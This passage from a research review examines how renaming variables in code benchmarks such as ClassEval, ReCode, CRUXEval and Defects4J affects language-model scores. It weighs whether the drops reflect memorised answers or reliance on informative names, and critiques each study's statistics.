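| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |
| Average drop, in points | – | 7.0 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 |

Scores fell in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick on ClassEval, where its score rose from 81.1% to 83.4% under placeholders. Its pass@3, the chance of at least one correct answer in three attempts, rose from 85.5% to 86.1%. Le and colleagues suggest that names are sometimes only interchangeable labels, so replacing them does no harm. But with 37 programs, each accounts for 2.7 points, so the gain could easily be noise. The same model lost 14.9 points under placeholders on LiveCodeBench.

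Ambiguous strings lowered scores on LiveCodeBench by 14.1 points, but misleading names lowered them by only 3.2. All four renamings remove the original names, so the drops should have been about the same if losing those names as cues for memory were the only cause. The ambiguous strings probably made the programs harder to trace, because a model that confuses `lI1lI1Il` with `lIl1I1lI` uses the wrong variable.

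False names lowered scores surprisingly little on LiveCodeBench. When the task is to follow the code, a distinct but wrong word may work better as a label than a string that resembles all the others. Misleading names may also have preserved some recall, because the program still looked like ordinary code. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Testing for remembered answers

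Le and colleagues looked for recall more directly by changing the inputs:

1. GPT-4o wrote new inputs for each program, chosen so that the correct output would differ from the one in the benchmark.
2. The researchers removed programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a wrong answer could easily match the old output by chance.
3. Each model predicted the output for the new inputs, first with the original names and then with ambiguous and misleading ones.
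4. The researchers counted the programs for which the model gave the old output instead of the new one.

Suppose the new input to `minimumCost` is `'010101'`, for which the correct answer is 9. A model that answers 2, the correct answer for the old input `'0011'`, may be repeating it from memory.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick showed the strongest signs of this:

| Model | Original names | Ambiguous strings | Misleading names |
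|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 gave two old outputs with the original names and none after renaming. Llama 4 Maverick gave none in either case.

GPT-4o's fall from 13 programs to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two remaining programs were not among the original 13, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if renaming had no effect. The other reductions are less certain.

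A match can also be an ordinary mistake. If the new input were `'0010'`, the correct answer would be 3, but a model that missed the second change, from 1 back to 0, would answer 2, the same as the old output. Le and colleagues didn't run the test on programs newer than the models' training data, which would have shown how often such coincidences occur. They also don't say how many new inputs they used, so the counts can't be turned into error rates. Still, renaming generally made the models less accurate, so ordinary mistakes should have produced more matches after renaming, but there were fewer.

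The counts therefore reasonably support the claim that names can trigger memorised answers. They also suggest that names aren't the only trigger, because GPT-4o and Llama together still gave 10 old outputs with ambiguous strings, compared with 22 before. Some of those 10 may be coincidences, and others may come from recognising the program's structure.

Recall does not explain most of the fall in accuracy, though. If it did, the renaming that suppressed recall most should also have lowered accuracy most. Misleading names removed more of GPT-4o's old outputs than ambiguous strings did, but they lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with 14.2 for ambiguous strings. Llama shows the same pattern, with drops of 4.7 and 23.8 points. DeepSeek V3 gave no old outputs on LiveCodeBench, yet it lost 7.5 points under ambiguous strings.

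Recall may still have affected the original scores. If a model remembers an answer that it could also work out, its score stays the same when the memory fails. A better measure would compare accuracy on old and new inputs under each set of names, because a stored answer helps only with the old input. If renaming lowered accuracy by the same amount on both, the cause would be the harder names.

### ClassEval-Obf

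Le and colleagues released their renamed version of ClassEval as a benchmark, ClassEval-Obf. It applies all four renamings to the same classes without changing their behaviour. They recommend it as a fairer test of whether models can reason about what code does, and report that most drops on it are between 3 and 7%.

They interpret these modest drops as a sign that the new benchmark reduces the influence of names. But a drop is the difference between the original and renamed scores, so its size can't show which version is the better measure.

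Averaging also obscures large differences between the renamings. DeepSeek V3, for example, lost 20.7 points under ambiguous strings and 0.2 points under borrowed terms. Anyone using ClassEval-Obf to test for memorisation should report the four scores separately and give little weight to the ambiguous strings, which seem to add the most difficulty unrelated to memorisation. The renamings are fixed and public, so future models may be trained on them.

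### ReCode's three renamings

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), an earlier benchmark, included the kind of name missing from ClassEval-Obf. It tested whether small changes to a prompt affect the code a model writes, in order to study robustness rather than contamination.

For the renaming tests, the model received a description of a function and the first half of its solution, then had to write the rest. The problems came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Wang and colleagues replaced only the most frequent variable in the partial solution, in three ways:

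- **Fixed placeholder:** the variable became `VAR_0`.
- **Random string:** it became a mixture of letters and digits, such as `z5`.
- **Model-proposed name:** CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code, suggested a replacement from the context.

To get the proposed name, the researchers hid every occurrence of the variable, and CodeBERT listed possible names and their probabilities for each position. They added up each name's probabilities across all positions and chose the name with the highest total. In a function that removes a character from a string, CodeBERT changed `s` to `lines`, a name that a programmer might use but that wrongly suggests several lines of text.

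The table shows the average scores of nine models, all versions of CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J.

| Variable name | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4% | 36.0% |
| Proposed by CodeBERT | 33.7% | 33.2% |
| `VAR_0` | 33.1% | 31.4% |
| Random string | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Random strings appear to lower the success rate most, but the scoring exaggerates their effect. Wang and colleagues generated five versions of each randomised task and counted it as solved only if the model succeeded on all five. The placeholder and CodeBERT's top choice never vary, so those tasks had only one version to solve.

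This difference alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a model solves 36% of tasks with the original names, and has a 95% chance of solving each of those tasks with any one random string. Its score would fall to about 34% on a single version. Its chance of solving all five versions of each of those tasks is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so its score would be about 28% under ReCode's rule.

Comparing the placeholder with CodeBERT's names is fairer. CodeBERT's names lowered the average score by almost 3 points on both benchmarks, and `VAR_0` lowered it further, by less than 1 point on HumanEval and about 2 on MBPP. Losing the exact name therefore seems to have mattered more than losing its meaning. However, CodeBERT's names were sometimes wrong, as with `lines`, so part of the first drop may also come from lost meaning.

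Some of the variation has little to do with names. GPT-J's score on MBPP rose from 17.6% to 20.7% with CodeBERT's names, and to 21.1% when the researchers instead swapped the two sides of a logical operation, for example changing `a < b` to `b > a`. Neither change clearly makes the task easier, so the model was probably sensitive to small changes of any kind.

ReCode is also a weak test for memorisation, because the prompt keeps the function's name, its description and half of the reference solution, and a model could recall the rest of the solution from any of them. Wang and colleagues had no held-out tasks to measure how much the new names alone lower a model's score.

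### Repeating the comparison on newer models

Later studies have repeated parts of ReCode, but mostly on small open models. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) applied the same three renamings to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They tested versions of CodeGen and InCoder and two newer models, Magicoder 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, but no closed commercial models. They suggest that larger models might be more robust.

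With CodeBERT's names, Magicoder's score fell from 86% to 66% in Java and from 74% to 65% in JavaScript. Qwen2.5-Coder's fell from 77% to 65% in Java and from 68% to 44% in JavaScript. However, adding an empty line after the code, which removes no information and hides no familiar name, lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's JavaScript score to 45%, almost as far as renaming a variable did. A test for memorisation could include a harmless formatting change like this one to show how much a model's score moves when nothing relevant has changed.

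Liu, Foundjem and colleagues added Llama 3 and CodeLlama to ReCode's models in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025). They grouped the three renamings as word-level changes, which makes their results less useful for comparing kinds of names. A chapter of Yang's *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reprints the ReCode study with its original models.

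Other researchers have tested larger models with some of these renamings. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) tested code-revision tools, using models that included DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, with random five-letter names and with the existing variable names shuffled. Neither renaming supplies a natural name. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that the more recent GPT-5.2 still fell from 99.24% to about 76.4% on CRUXEval, another output-prediction benchmark, after variable renaming.

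## Nonsense names: memorisation or reliance on informative names

Three 2026 studies found that models performed worse on renamed code, but they explained the drop differently. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues used it to look for memorisation. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr took it as a sign that models don't understand code robustly. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues argued that models depend too heavily on names.

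### Memorisation advantage

Djiré and colleagues define memorisation advantage as the difference between a model's performance on material it saw in training and its performance on similar material it didn't see:

memorisation advantage = |*p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x*′)|

Here *x* and *y* are an input and its answer from the training data, *x*′ is a similar but unseen input, and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to *y*.

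They couldn't compute this directly because they didn't know exactly what the models had seen. Instead, they measured how sharply performance fell as they changed the input. They assumed that a small change ruins a memorised answer at once, whereas an answer based on general skill gets worse gradually. For tasks that start from code, the test had three steps:

1. Rename variables to random strings at five levels, replacing more variables at each level.
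2. Ask the model for three answers at each level and average their scores.
3. Find the largest fall between one level and the next.

If *s*ₖ is the average score at level *k*, and level 0 is the original code, then:

sensitivity = max (*s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₊₁)

The paper's own formula uses an edit distance, which rises as answers get worse, but its algorithm uses a performance score, as here.

Sensitivity differs from a masking drop. A model whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 in five equal steps has a sensitivity of 0.1, while one that loses the same amount in a single step has a sensitivity of 0.5. Random variation also raises sensitivity. A score that alternates between 0.8 and 0.6 gives a sensitivity of 0.2 even if renaming has no effect. Djiré and colleagues averaged three runs, which makes the figure steadier but doesn't remove this bias.

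Code-generation tasks start from a description, so Djiré and colleagues paraphrased the description for these tasks and left names alone. The paper's most striking result, a sensitivity of about 0.8 for StarCoder on the APPS collection of programming problems, comes from these paraphrases and isn't evidence about names. The researchers suspect memorisation there, and they say StarCoder's training data included APPS. But they say it also included CodeContests, another of their benchmarks, where StarCoder showed no comparable peak.

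### Sensitivity by model, task and benchmark

The study covered eight open models and 19 benchmarks. The table shows the tasks on which the researchers renamed variables.

| Task | Usual sensitivity | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 0.4–0.7 | – |
| Repairing programs | 0.5–0.8 | Defects4J, 0.2–0.4 |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | 0.4–0.8 | CVEFixes, below 0.1 |
| Summarising code | Below 0.3 | – |

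StarCoder was among the most sensitive models when writing tests and repairing programs. Qwen2.5-Coder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks, including those with paraphrased descriptions.

The low figures for Defects4J and for CVEFixes, a collection of fixes for known security flaws, surprised the researchers, because many people suspect that models have memorised both. They concluded that the models may have learned general patterns from this code. They also suggested that a model that has seen the same code many times may learn to recognise it despite small changes, in which case low figures don't rule out memorisation. High figures are ambiguous too, because a model that never learned to solve that kind of problem well may also fail on renamed code.

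High sensitivity can therefore come from memorisation or weak skill, and low sensitivity from strong skill or very thorough memorisation. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove which is the cause without the training data.

Comparisons between tasks also depend on how each task is scored. In Shen and colleagues' tests, summaries of code with its original names scored only about 19 out of 100 for overlap with a reference summary, which left little room for the score to fall. If Djiré and colleagues' measure was similarly strict, that alone could explain why summarising looked so robust. *When Names Disappear*, which used a model to grade the summaries, found large falls in summarising scores.

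### Renaming on CRUXEval

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr studied output prediction on the CRUXEval benchmark. Gu, Rozière and colleagues built the benchmark in *CRUXEval* (2024) by having the model Code Llama 34B write short Python functions and keeping 800 of them. Each has 3 to 13 lines and the uninformative name `f`. One function takes a list called `nums` and uses a loop to copy some of its numbers onto the end. If the list has five numbers, the loop copies the fourth from the end, then the third from the end, the second from the end and the last, counting each time from the current end of the list, which grows with every copy.

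For the input `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, the correct output is `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]`. GPT-4 answered `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, apparently because it did not account for the list growing while the loop runs. A name such as `nums` is little help in tracking that growth.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr took their replacement names from 50 popular Python projects, picking common names more often. The new names were real words unrelated to the code; `nums` might become `path`, for example. Across 14 models, accuracy fell by an average of 4.3 percentage points, or 2.8 points without GPT-5.2. The drop was statistically significant for six models.

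### Why GPT-5.2 fell so far

GPT-5.2 lost more than 23 points under renaming. It lost almost as much when the researchers kept the names but rewrote the code in other ways, such as by swapping the two sides of an operation or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Two other experiments in the paper help explain why.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.24% | 99.24% | 97.20% |
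| Names | 75.75% | 98.37% | 93.88% |
| Other features of the code | 76.40% | 95.79% | 87.92% |
| Inputs only | 79.61% | 99.36% | 96.61% |
| Prompt only | 76.17% | 99.42% | 97.08% |

The last two rows cover 684 of the functions. The original scores on these functions were nearly the same as in the first row. In the "prompt only" test, the functions and inputs stayed as published, but the prompt included an instruction to pay attention to types and possible errors.

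Memorisation could explain the first four rows. CRUXEval came out in January 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page gives a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, so the answers may have been in the model's training data. The fifth row is harder to explain this way. With the new instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 76.17% on the published inputs and 75.98% on new ones, so any earlier exposure to the answers gave it no visible advantage. A model that had memorised a function's output should still produce it when the instructions change, so memorisation could explain this row only if it depended on the exact wording of the original prompt.

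The new instructions also made GPT-5.2 wrongly predict that the program would crash in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr couldn't explain the remaining errors.

Settings are another possible cause. The researchers used each company's defaults, and by default GPT-5.2 answers without a separate reasoning stage. OpenAI recommends in *Using GPT-5.2* that users ask the model to outline its steps at this setting, but the CRUXEval prompt calls for only the answer. Under similar conditions, GPT-4 scored 63%, compared with 81% when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o scored 71% in *CodeCrash*. About 76% is therefore plausible for GPT-5.2 answering directly, and the 99% on the original benchmark is the surprising figure.

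A difference in reasoning settings could easily produce a gap of this size. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning turned up and with it off or at a minimum. On their harder programs, the gaps between the two settings ranged from 33.1 to 55.2 points. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimal reasoning.

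The scoring method may also have affected the results. The researchers' software searched each response for a completed assertion and accepted the response if any assertion in it was correct. A model that gave several answers in one run and a single answer in another could therefore score differently without any change in ability. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 98.37% at least shows that the renamed programs were sound.

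The most likely explanation is that the original GPT-5.2 run differed from the others in some way, although the paper doesn't record a difference. Repeating every condition with reasoning fixed first at "none" and then at "high", and saving the full responses, would settle the question. Until then, the 23-point fall is equally weak evidence for memorisation and for reliance on names.

### The case for reliance on names

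Shen and colleagues accept that names are useful. Programmers usually choose names that describe the code, so a model trained on ordinary code learns to trust them, and will apply that habit to programs it has never seen. Trouble comes when the names are missing or wrong. The researchers' framework, Face/Off, compares three renamings:

- **Perturbative:** natural names with a similar meaning, which the researchers selected using CodeBERT.
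- **Anonymous:** placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`.
- **Confusing:** names from a different, randomly chosen function.

For three of the four tasks, Shen and colleagues used 600 functions with descriptions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of public code. In the fourth, models completed HumanEval functions without seeing the problem description. For code search, the table shows the average results of three encoding models. For the other tasks, it shows the average results of four older language models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

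| Task | Original | Natural | Placeholder | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a description fits the code (accuracy) | 87.8% | 83.6% | 80.0% | 67.2% |
| Finding the code that fits a description (reciprocal rank) | 92.8 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 43.4 |
| Summarising code (ROUGE-L) | 18.6 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 13.7 |
| Completing code (pass@1) | 75.9% | 68.3% | 74.2% | 56.8% |

The reciprocal rank is 100 if the right function comes first in the search results, 50 if it comes second, and so on. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference wording appears in the same order. The paper gives two figures for GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy with placeholders on the first task, 67.6% and 71.5%. The average here uses the lower one.

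Confusing names lowered performance the most on every task. Lost recall alone can't explain this, because all three renamings hide the original names. The researchers tested the effect of false names more directly by having each model choose between a function's correct description and that of the function that had supplied the confusing names. With placeholders, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 were about 99% accurate, almost the same as with the original names. With confusing names, their accuracy fell to between 73 and 79%. GPT-3.5-turbo dropped from 92.8% to 81.4% with placeholders and to 52.4% with confusing names, close to chance.

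In one code completion example, GPT-3.5-turbo received the start of a function that calculates how far numbers lie from their average, but with names such as `even_odd_count`. It wrote code to count even and odd numbers instead of finishing the calculation. When placeholders replaced these names, it completed the function correctly.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether any change to the code would have the same effect. They inserted a block of code that did nothing and left the names alone. On the first task, three of the models lost less than 1 point, compared with 5 to 9 points with placeholders. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 14 points from the useless block, more than it lost from placeholders, so its results are weak evidence about names in particular.

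In the type-inference test, where the surrounding code already gave the answer, replacing one variable's name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. However, this control can't rule out memorisation, because every other name stayed the same.

Training on renamed code provides better evidence. Shen and colleagues trained three small models to summarise code, first on ordinary examples and then on an equal mix of ordinary examples and examples with placeholder names. The mix reduced the gap between original and placeholder scores from 5.8, 5.9 and 8.6 points to 3.4, 3.4 and 3.5, while the original scores changed by less than 1 point. Training on placeholders in other programs can't help the models recall the test programs, so a large part of the gap must have come from their inexperience with such names.

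*Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested how well models recognise which algorithm a piece of code implements. With random names, the models found 4 to 5 percentage points fewer of the algorithms, but a larger share of their identifications were correct. Losing the ability to recall memorised code wouldn't predict that improvement. One possible reason for it is that a method called `sort` could no longer mislead the models into reporting a particular sorting algorithm that wasn't there.

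### Where the two explanations disagree

Both explanations predict a drop when public code with good names receives opaque ones. They make different predictions in three other cases.

| Case | If the drop comes from lost recall | If the drop comes from lost information |
|---|---|---|
| Natural replacement names | About as large as with opaque names | Much smaller than with opaque names |
| Short algorithmic code with uninformative names | Large if the model memorised the code | Small |
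| Held-out code | None | About the same as on public code |

Of the three studies, only Shen and colleagues' tested natural names, and the results don't fully fit either explanation. In the first two tasks, natural names lowered scores a little over half as much as placeholders did, and in summarising almost 90% as much. In code completion, they lowered the score by 7.6 points, while placeholders lowered it by only 1.7. Lost recall could account for some of these drops, since CodeSearchNet and HumanEval are both public and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may have affected their results. But CodeBERT sometimes generates names that are slightly wrong, and in code completion a misleading name may lower the score more than a meaningless one. More accurate natural names would make the test more decisive.

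Replacing names has little effect on CRUXEval, which is what reliance on names would predict, because CRUXEval functions have no informative name to lose. *CodeCrash* replaced names with placeholders and asked 17 models to predict outputs without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points on CRUXEval and 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, whose functions have meaningful names. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr found a drop close to the CRUXEval figure, 2.8 points excluding GPT-5.2. Shen and colleagues found that replacing a function's name hurts summaries more than replacing the name of a parameter or variable, which is consistent with this explanation.

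However, LiveCodeBench programs are solutions that people submitted to a programming website, while the CRUXEval functions were generated by a model for the benchmark. Models are more likely to have memorised the LiveCodeBench programs, so if nonsense names disrupt recall, that would also cause a larger drop on LiveCodeBench. A fairer comparison would use programs that models are equally likely to have seen in training but that have different kinds of names.

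None of the three studies tested the third case, renaming on held-out code. Djiré and colleagues included one benchmark written to be free of contamination, LBPP, but because it tests code generation, they paraphrased its descriptions instead of renaming identifiers. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr created new inputs for the CRUXEval functions but left combining these with new names for later work. In *ALIAS* (2026), the researchers controlled which tasks their models trained on, and renaming still lowered correctness on unseen tasks by 4.9 points for a Qwen model and 1.3 points for a Gemma model.

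## Model-written synonyms in program repair: Defects4J and GitBug-Java

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real Java bugs after replacing identifiers with natural synonyms. The bugs come from Defects4J, an old benchmark that models have probably seen, and GitBug-Java, a newer one whose creators chose recent bugs to avoid overlap with training data. Metamorphic testing changes a program's text but not its behaviour, then checks whether a model still answers correctly.

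### The bugs and the repair task

Defects4J came out in 2014 and has grown to 854 bugs from well-known Java projects. Most of these bugs were 10 to 15 years old when *GitBug-Java* (Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus, 2024) introduced the newer benchmark of the same name. GitBug-Java contains 199 bugs that developers fixed in 55 projects between January and October 2023.

De Koning and colleagues kept only bugs that can be fixed by changing one function. The study began as a master's thesis, *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair* (2025), in which de Koning counted 520 such bugs in Defects4J and 52 in GitBug-Java.

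For each bug, the model received the faulty function, its documentation, a failing test and the error message. It had to explain the cause and then rewrite the function. The researchers sent ten separate prompts for the original version and ten for the altered one:

success rate = prompts with at least one patch that passes every test / 10

The three closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) generated five patches per prompt, while the four open models generated one. This gives the closed models an advantage over the open ones, but doesn't affect the comparison between a model's two scores. A patch that passes the tests may still be wrong, and the researchers had too many patches to check by hand.

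### How CodeCocoon rewrites a function

The researchers' tool, CodeCocoon, makes nine kinds of change. Three rename the function, its parameters and its local variables. The other six alter the structure, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, moving an `else if` into a nested `if`, or changing `a > b` to `b < a`. CodeCocoon makes every change that fits the function, so the altered version usually combines several.

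CodeCocoon generates new names by showing GPT-4o-mini the code and prompting it for a synonym that suits the context. It doesn't change names with a special meaning in Java, such as `toString`. In one function from the Apache Commons Lang library, `pattern` became `template`, `appendTo` became `resultBuffer` and `pos` became `position`. The function's name changed from `appendQuotedString` to `appendEscapedString`, which is slightly inaccurate because the function copies all the text inside quotation marks, and escaping matters only when that text itself contains a quotation mark.

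De Koning and colleagues excluded random strings and other unnatural changes because a model may fail on code that no programmer would write, and such a failure is weak evidence of how it performs on real code.

As in Ma and colleagues' study, the masking leaves clues about which project the code comes from. The names of classes and other functions stay the same, and the error message can contain a full path such as `org.jfree.chart.renderer.GrayPaintScale`, which identifies the charting library JFreeChart.

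### The fall on Defects4J

All seven models did worse on the altered bugs, and every drop was statistically significant. Each model's averages cover only bugs it had solved at least once in their original form.

| Model | Bugs | Original | Altered | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.31% | 72.42% | 4.89 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.93% | 61.92% | 4.01 | 6% |
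| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.17% | 51.36% | 5.81 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.38% | 36.07% | 8.31 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.08% | 19.11% | 15.98 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.64% | 18.73% | 6.91 | 27% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.89% | 6.11% | 7.78 | 56% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 4.1% to 15.98%, but these are percentage points, and the 4.1 is probably a typo for 4.01. The 15.98-point drop was for Llama 3.1, which lost almost half of its successes.

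The choice of bugs exaggerates these falls, because a bug enters the average only if the model fixes the original at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of fixing each bug on any attempt, whichever version it sees. About 65% of the bugs will be included, and their success rate will average about 15% on the originals but still 10% on the altered versions. The score therefore appears to fall by about 5 points even though the changes had no effect.

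This bias is largest for weak models. If StarCoder2 had the same chance of about 7.5% of fixing every bug, filtering alone could raise its average on the original versions to 13.89%. Its average on the altered versions would then be 7.5% even if the changes had no effect. The measured average was 6.11%, so most of StarCoder2's fall could come from the filter.

In the thesis, de Koning used a fairer filter that treated both versions alike, removing a bug only if the three closed models always failed or always succeeded on both versions. This left 401 bugs. The falls were then 2.5 points for GPT-4o, 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.1 for Claude, all still statistically significant. These are better estimates of the effect on the closed models, and they are small compared with the falls of about 25 points or more that Ma and colleagues found on Java bugs with names written by GPT-4o.

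### The newer bugs in GitBug-Java

De Koning and colleagues reported GitBug-Java results only for the closed models.

| Model | Change on Defects4J | Change on GitBug-Java | GitBug-Java bugs in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.89 points | +0.27 points | 37 |
| GPT-4o | −4.01 points | +1.76 points | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −5.81 points | −8.67 points | 15 |

None of the changes on GitBug-Java was statistically significant. If its bugs were true held-out tasks, the difference between the changes on the two benchmarks would suggest that recall added about 5 points to Claude's score on Defects4J and 6 to GPT-4o's. The same calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives −3 points, which makes no sense as a measure of recall. GitBug-Java has so few bugs that a single one can decide the result. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on one bug fell from 100% to 30%, which accounts for more than half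 of its average fall.

The sample also lacks variety. Of the 35 GitBug-Java bugs left after the thesis's filter, 23 came from one application, Traccar. Another five came from jsoup, an HTML parser that also supplied bugs to Defects4J.

The bugs may not be held out either. Silva and colleagues chose fixes from 2023 because these came after the training data of the notable models of the time, but de Koning and colleagues tested later models. They give cutoffs of October 2023 for both GPT-4o models and about November 2023 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and developers had made nearly all of the fixes by then. The Claude date may be a year too early, since Anthropic released the model in February 2025. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) gives cutoffs in 2024 for two of the open models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

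GitBug-Java was probably still less exposed than Defects4J, because its fixes had been public for months rather than years and fewer people had copied or discussed them. Ramos and colleagues found 80% of Defects4J's projects in version 2.1 of *The Stack*, compared with 38.9% of GitBug-Java's. The contrast is weaker for a model trained in 2026, because both benchmarks are now old public code.

### Names or structure

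CodeCocoon altered names and structure together, so the researchers never measured the effect of renaming alone. They looked for a statistical link between how often each kind of change occurred in a function and how far its success rate fell. A function with many local variables undergoes more renaming, but it is also likely to be longer, which could make its success rate fall further for reasons other than renaming.

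Nested `else if` statements were most clearly linked to lower scores, for both Claude and GPT-4o. Renaming usually mattered only when combined with a structural change. For Gemma 2, however, renaming variables alone was linked to lower scores (*p* = 0.03).

Nine kinds of change give up to 129 single effects, pairs and triples to test for each model. Chance alone could make about six of them significant at the usual 5% level, and Gemma 2 had six. Claude also had six, but its results are more convincing because all had *p*-values below 0.01 and involved nested `else if` statements. In the thesis, however, a different statistical test suggested that Claude was especially sensitive to renaming. Because the conclusion depends so much on the choice of test, the study can't show how much of the fall came from names.

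Rabbi and Yang (2026), in *HEJ-Robust*, applied each kind of change separately. They started with 164 short Java programs, based on HumanEval problems, into which other researchers had inserted bugs by hand. In each renamed program, they changed only one name, using natural replacements suggested by CodeBERT and a related model. The table shows the published pass@10, the share of bugs for which at least one of ten patches passed the tests, before and after renaming.

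| Model | Local variable | Function | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLBART base | 14.53% → 6.54% | 19.46% → 18.13% | 17.86% → 18.69% |
| PLBART large | 21.88% → 9.91% | 23.98% → 22.80% | 22.60% → 23.33% |
| CodeT5 small | 19.35% → 8.26% | 21.16% → 19.46% | 20.30% → 19.10% |
| CodeT5 base | 24.81% → 12.28% | 25.87% → 24.37% | 24.77% → 24.41% |
| CodeT5 large | 23.66% → 11.50% | 24.75% → 23.98% | 24.41% → 23.70% |

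These percentages seem to contain a calculation error. Another test used only seven bugs, so every score should be a multiple of 14.3%, but the published scores include 12.5%, 22.22% and 30%. Those are 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, as if the researchers had added the number of fixed bugs to the total before dividing. The local-variable scores fit the same pattern. If so, PLBART base fixed 17 of 100 bugs before renaming and 7 afterwards, and the models' scores fell by 58 to 63% in relative terms, rather than the published 50 to 57%.

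Either way, renaming one local variable cut the number of fixes by more than half, while renaming a parameter made almost no difference. Replacing a loop lowered the published scores by 5 to 17% in relative terms. Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models had learned to rely on familiar patterns of names. This doesn't explain why parameters mattered so little, since the same method supplied their new names. The tool may have damaged some programs when it renamed local variables, and Rabbi and Yang don't describe running the known fixes on the renamed code to check.

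The models were small, older ones that other researchers had trained specifically for program repair, so the results may not carry over to current models. The results are still useful here because the models had probably never seen these hand-made bugs. If the result for local variables is sound, replacing a single name with a natural alternative can halve a repair score even when the model has not memorised the fix.

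### Does familiar code suffer more?

De Koning and colleagues also checked whether scores fell further on code that already had a high probability under the models. They measured this with negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more probable text. If a low value is a sign of memorisation, changing the code should reduce scores most for bugs in files with low values.

Ramos and colleagues had already measured this for several open models. The table shows their averages for the models in the repair study, along with De Koning and colleagues' correlations. A positive correlation means scores fell further on files with lower values.

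| Model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java code from 2024 | Correlation with the fall | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.303 | 0.0011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 0.165 | 0.0472 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.218 | 0.0491 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.0798 |

The correlations are weak to moderate. Gemma 2's coefficient of 0.303 means that the ranking of files by likelihood accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ranking of falls. Gemma 2's correlation is also the only one that remains significant after a standard correction for testing four models, and the only one that was significant in the thesis, where de Koning selected the bugs differently.

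These coefficients cover only the more predictable half of the files. Among the least predictable files, the falls grew again for Gemma 2, Mistral and StarCoder2. De Koning and colleagues suggest that the models had low confidence on this code, so small changes easily disrupted their output. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that a large fall can occur in either the most or the least predictable files.

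A low value can also come from simple or conventional code. A model can predict a standard loop or a short function that returns a field without having seen the file. The average covers the whole file, including comments, and many Apache files open with the same licence notice. Conventional code is probably easier to repair too, and if a model nearly always fixes a bug, its success rate on that bug can fall further. A correlation could therefore appear without any recall. De Koning acknowledges in the thesis that likelihood depends heavily on how natural the code is.

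Ramos and colleagues found only limited signs of memorisation in the Llama 3.1 family, yet Llama 3.1 8B had the largest fall in points on Defects4J. General fragility seems to explain most of that fall better than recall does. Comparing bugs with similar original success rates, in functions of similar length and style, would be a stronger test of the link with likelihood.

### Signs of a remembered fix

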